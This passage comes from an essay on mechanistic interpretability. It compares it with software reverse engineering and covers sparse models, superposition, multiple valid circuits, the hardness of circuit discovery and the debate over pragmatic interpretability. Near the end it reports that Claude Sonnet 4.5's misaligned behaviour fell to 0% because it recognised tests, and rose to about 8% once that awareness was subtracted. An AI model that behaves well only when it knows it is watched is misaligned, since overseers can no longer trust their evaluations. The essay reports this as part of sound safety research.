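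It is also unclear how much we can learn about a dense model from a separately trained sparse one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one design to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits in a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Much of the apparently high overlap in attention heads came from how the method broke ties between equally scored heads, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

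### Limiting how many neurons are active

Another way to separate a network's variables is to keep its weights dense but let only a few neurons be active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. In each MLP layer, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons are active at any position.

A language model was used to test whether the neurons had clear meanings. It described what activated each neuron, then used that description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons to match the dense model's loss, although it used very few of them at once.

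The circuits were small here too. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the predicted token at least 95% of its original probability, and the median was 12 neurons. The researchers trained all their models from the same random seed, so the results don't show whether the same neurons would appear in another training run.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller dense MLP layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. Training mixed the variables together again when the layer had fewer neurons to store them in, even though the layer it was imitating was readable.

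## Can a network be reverse-engineered without conventions?

Nobody can read every instruction in a large binary, so reverse engineers use conventions to decide what they can skip. A trained network has only weaker substitutes, and an analyst has to find most of them again for each model. If large programs are readable only because of conventions, a network with billions of weights can't be read at all.

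This argument assumes that conventions are necessary, when they might only save time. Some software has few of them, so we can check.

### Assembly code and unfamiliar firmware

A programmer who writes in assembly language can ignore the ABI wherever the code doesn't interact with outside code. The program might pass an argument in any register, return two results at once or jump into the middle of another routine. Analysts can still read it, because `add rax, rsi` does the same thing in every program. To find out what rsi holds, they look for the instruction that last wrote to it, even if that means reading several other routines first. This takes longer than relying on a convention, but each step still has a definite answer.

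Nanda's notes in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* describe a harder case, a binary that Yona might extract from a router without knowing its operating system, its programming language or sometimes even its processor. Yona would reason from the fact that any such program must have loops, move data in and out of memory, and refer to registers by some kind of number. Instructions for whole-number arithmetic might take one byte and others two. If the router connects to the internet, some part of the code must handle that. Any pattern that fits one of these expectations gives the analyst a place to start.

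Conventions are not strictly necessary, but analysts of software that doesn't follow them can still rely on the processor's fixed instruction set, even if they first have to work it out. A network is easier in this respect, because anyone with the model file normally knows exactly which operations it performs.

Software also has exact values. A program that compares a byte with 7 takes one branch if they match and another if they don't, so a single wrong prediction can refute an analyst's theory. Most explanations of networks are approximate. When the simple pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues raised a model's loss, it was impossible to tell from the increase alone whether the pieces left out unimportant detail or a mechanism that matters.

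Finally, a reverse engineer can consider how the programmer would have thought, as Yona does when he asks which of several reasonable methods that person would have chosen. The solver of the Jane Street puzzle succeeded this way, by guessing that a designer would have used a hash function. A trained network has no programmer who chose its methods, but an analyst can ask what would have reduced the training loss. This works well for induction heads, but less well when training finds a method that few people would think of, such as adding numbers by taking midpoints on a circle.

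### A giant function and a scrambled memory

Olah argued in 2022 that functions matter less than variables for understanding a program. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, he wrote, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "seems terrifying".

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a program has variables $x$ and $y$. Inlining every function removes the boundaries, but an instruction that adds 5 to $x$ still does just that. Now suppose the program never stores $x$ or $y$, only $s = x + y$ and $t = x - y$. Adding 5 to $x$ means adding 5 to both $s$ and $t$. Doubling $y$ becomes

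$$s \to \frac{3s - t}{2}, \qquad t \to \frac{3t - s}{2}.$$

Neither update looks like doubling. But an analyst who thinks of computing $(s+t)/2$ and $(s-t)/2$ recovers $x$ and $y$, and the program becomes simple again. A rotated residual stream poses the same kind of problem in thousands of dimensions instead of two.

Superposition is worse because there are more variables than dimensions to store them in. For example, three features that are each on or off can be stored in two dimensions along directions 120° apart. If only one is on, its direction identifies it. If all three are on, their vectors cancel and the result is zero, the same as when all three are off, so no change of coordinates can distinguish the two cases.

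Olah's argument can still hold despite this, because it requires only that activations break down into parts that people can understand separately, not that each variable has its own location. Olah suggests defining features as these independent units, or as whatever a network would give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model fits the second definition, since most of its neurons had recognisable meanings when it had many more neurons.

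It is not known whether ordinary networks break down this way throughout. Sparse autoencoders trained repeatedly on the same model find many of the same features, but each run also divides part of the space differently. The tool may be unreliable, or that part of the space may have no preferred set of variables, which is the situation that worried Olah.

### Several correct explanations of one network

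Even with clear variables, an analyst might find more than one explanation that works. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The two methods agree on all four possible input pairs. If a network contains neurons for both methods, either group of neurons may be enough to produce the right answer.

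Méloux and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. They either found a circuit and then interpreted it, or proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts, both approaches produced many valid explanations. A network could contain several circuits that made no errors, a circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal states. The number of explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

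*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found signs of the problem beyond toy networks, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though it leaves open whether circuits made of features have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studied three families of language models, testing every subset of the neurons that an analyst would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions than giving the same neurons values from other inputs.

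Decompilers also have to choose between explanations, such as `g(a)` and `g(a, b)` in the worked example. But both explanations involve the same instructions, and a debugger can confirm which instructions run. In a dense network, nearly every weight takes part in every prediction, so there is no similar record of which parts were responsible for a given prediction.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the circuits may be enough to show one way the network can get its answer, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour has to find all of them, or another circuit may take over. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers explanations that organisations file as formal evidence, and finds that defensible choices of method led to different circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. An auditor who received one would therefore need to know how the analyst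 had chosen it.

Experiments can still rule out some explanations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) argues that changing a network's internal state can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behavior. Researchers can use a pilot experiment to predict how much testing a claim will need, so they could register the claim and the planned amount of testing in advance, as is done for clinical trials.

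Sun and Toneva try to avoid choosing a single explanation. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They then test whether two networks share an explanation without saying what it is. They create variants of a network by altering parts that don't seem to affect the task. If the two networks share an explanation, variants of one should be no more similar to each other than to the other network.

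Sun and Toneva applied this test to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia models, for which earlier researchers had found one circuit in each family. A score near 1 indicates a shared explanation. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that an analyst could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B. That would save a lot of work, but the test relies on the earlier circuits to decide which parts are safe to alter. The Pythia models also share their training data, which could make their internal vectors similar for reasons other than a shared explanation.

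### How hard is it to find the smallest circuit?

An analyst can read every weight in a network, change any of them and rerun the model as often as needed. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether this access makes circuits easy to find. They considered networks made only of MLP layers and posed two questions:

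- **One input:** is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input?
- **All inputs:** is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output on every possible input?

Checking every subset of neurons is infeasible, because even 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ subsets. The researchers proved that both questions are NP-hard, so no method can answer them efficiently for every network unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard are actually easy.

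One of their proofs hides a known hard problem inside a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph (a set of points with lines between some of them) contains $k$ points that are all connected to one another. The proof builds a four-layer network with a neuron for each point, a neuron for each line, one input and one output. It sets the weights so that a circuit of

$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

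neurons can reproduce the output only if such a group exists. For $k = 3$, the circuit has three neurons for points, three for the lines between them and two for the input and output, or eight in total. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also solve the graph problem.

Settling for a nearly minimal circuit doesn't generally help. The proofs rule out efficient methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or as close to it in percentage terms as the user wants. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), the same researchers show that the problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Requiring a circuit to work on all inputs makes it harder still. They suggest this partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail on other inputs.

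Some easier problems are still useful to solve. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. An analyst can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs if removing them all would change the output. The result may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the circuit-finding method ACDC works in much the same way, which could explain why it sometimes gives good results but can't guarantee the smallest circuit. Researchers can also easily find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, as they do when they scan a model for heads with a known behaviour.

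These theorems concern the hardest networks anyone could construct, not necessarily the ones that training produces. Software has even worse theoretical limits, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. Yet reverse engineers often establish this for particular programs, because programmers and compilers put so much regular structure into real code. The hardness results therefore show that access to the weights isn't enough and that an efficient method has to exploit some structure in the network, but they don't show that networks are unreadable.

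Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests that they don't, because existing methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. One way to add such structure is to train a network to be sparse.

### Is full reverse engineering a sensible goal?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should expect mechanistic interpretability to fail. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They also doubt that about a paragraph of explanation could capture a model whose weights fill terabytes. If it could, the model could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation would have to omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

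The argument about length is convincing against anyone who hopes for a short explanation of a whole model, but Olah expected the work to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. An engineer can explain how an operating system opens a file, even though nobody can explain the whole system in a paragraph. Explaining one part can also reveal an unusual case. Gao and colleagues, for example, used a circuit to predict that their model would misjudge long nested lists.

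The comparison with the weather is harder to assess. Meteorologists can ignore single molecules because their effects average out, but changing one instruction can break a program. Networks show some resemblance to both. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. But in Bushnaq and colleagues' model, removing a single piece of a query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads.

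Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performs one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead, and using them to monitor and steer models directly.

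Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the original goal in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave wrong assumptions in place for a long time. As evidence of progress, he contrasts the 2022 name circuit, which has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each, with sparse-model circuits that explain similarly complex behaviours using about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because those models were trained to be readable. Gao also concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He considers this useful because it leaves a clear way to measure improvement. He proposes a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1 as a possible next goal.

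Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, gave up aiming for complete reverse engineering after disappointing progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the decision, lists obstacles such as superposition, persistent errors in sparse autoencoders and self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed one. The team also sees no sign that inherently readable models will become cheap enough to use for the most capable systems. It doesn't rule out complete reverse engineering, but wants researchers to judge it by what it helps them do.

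*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model recognised that it was being tested. To correct for this, researchers took the difference between the model's internal vectors for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to find a circuit to do this, but it can be difficult to confirm that such a change affects only the model's awareness of being tested.

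This is close to how Yona describes expert reverse engineering, where complete decompilation is rarely the goal. Someone looking for a vulnerability can stop after finding one, but showing that a program contains no back door, or that a model has no hidden goal, requires a more complete analysis. A reply to Gao's post argues that to be certain of an answer about one part of a network, an analyst has to show that nothing elsewhere invalidates it. In a binary, register rules and separate stack frames help limit what the unread code can affect, whereas in a transformer any earlier layer can write to the vector that a later one reads.
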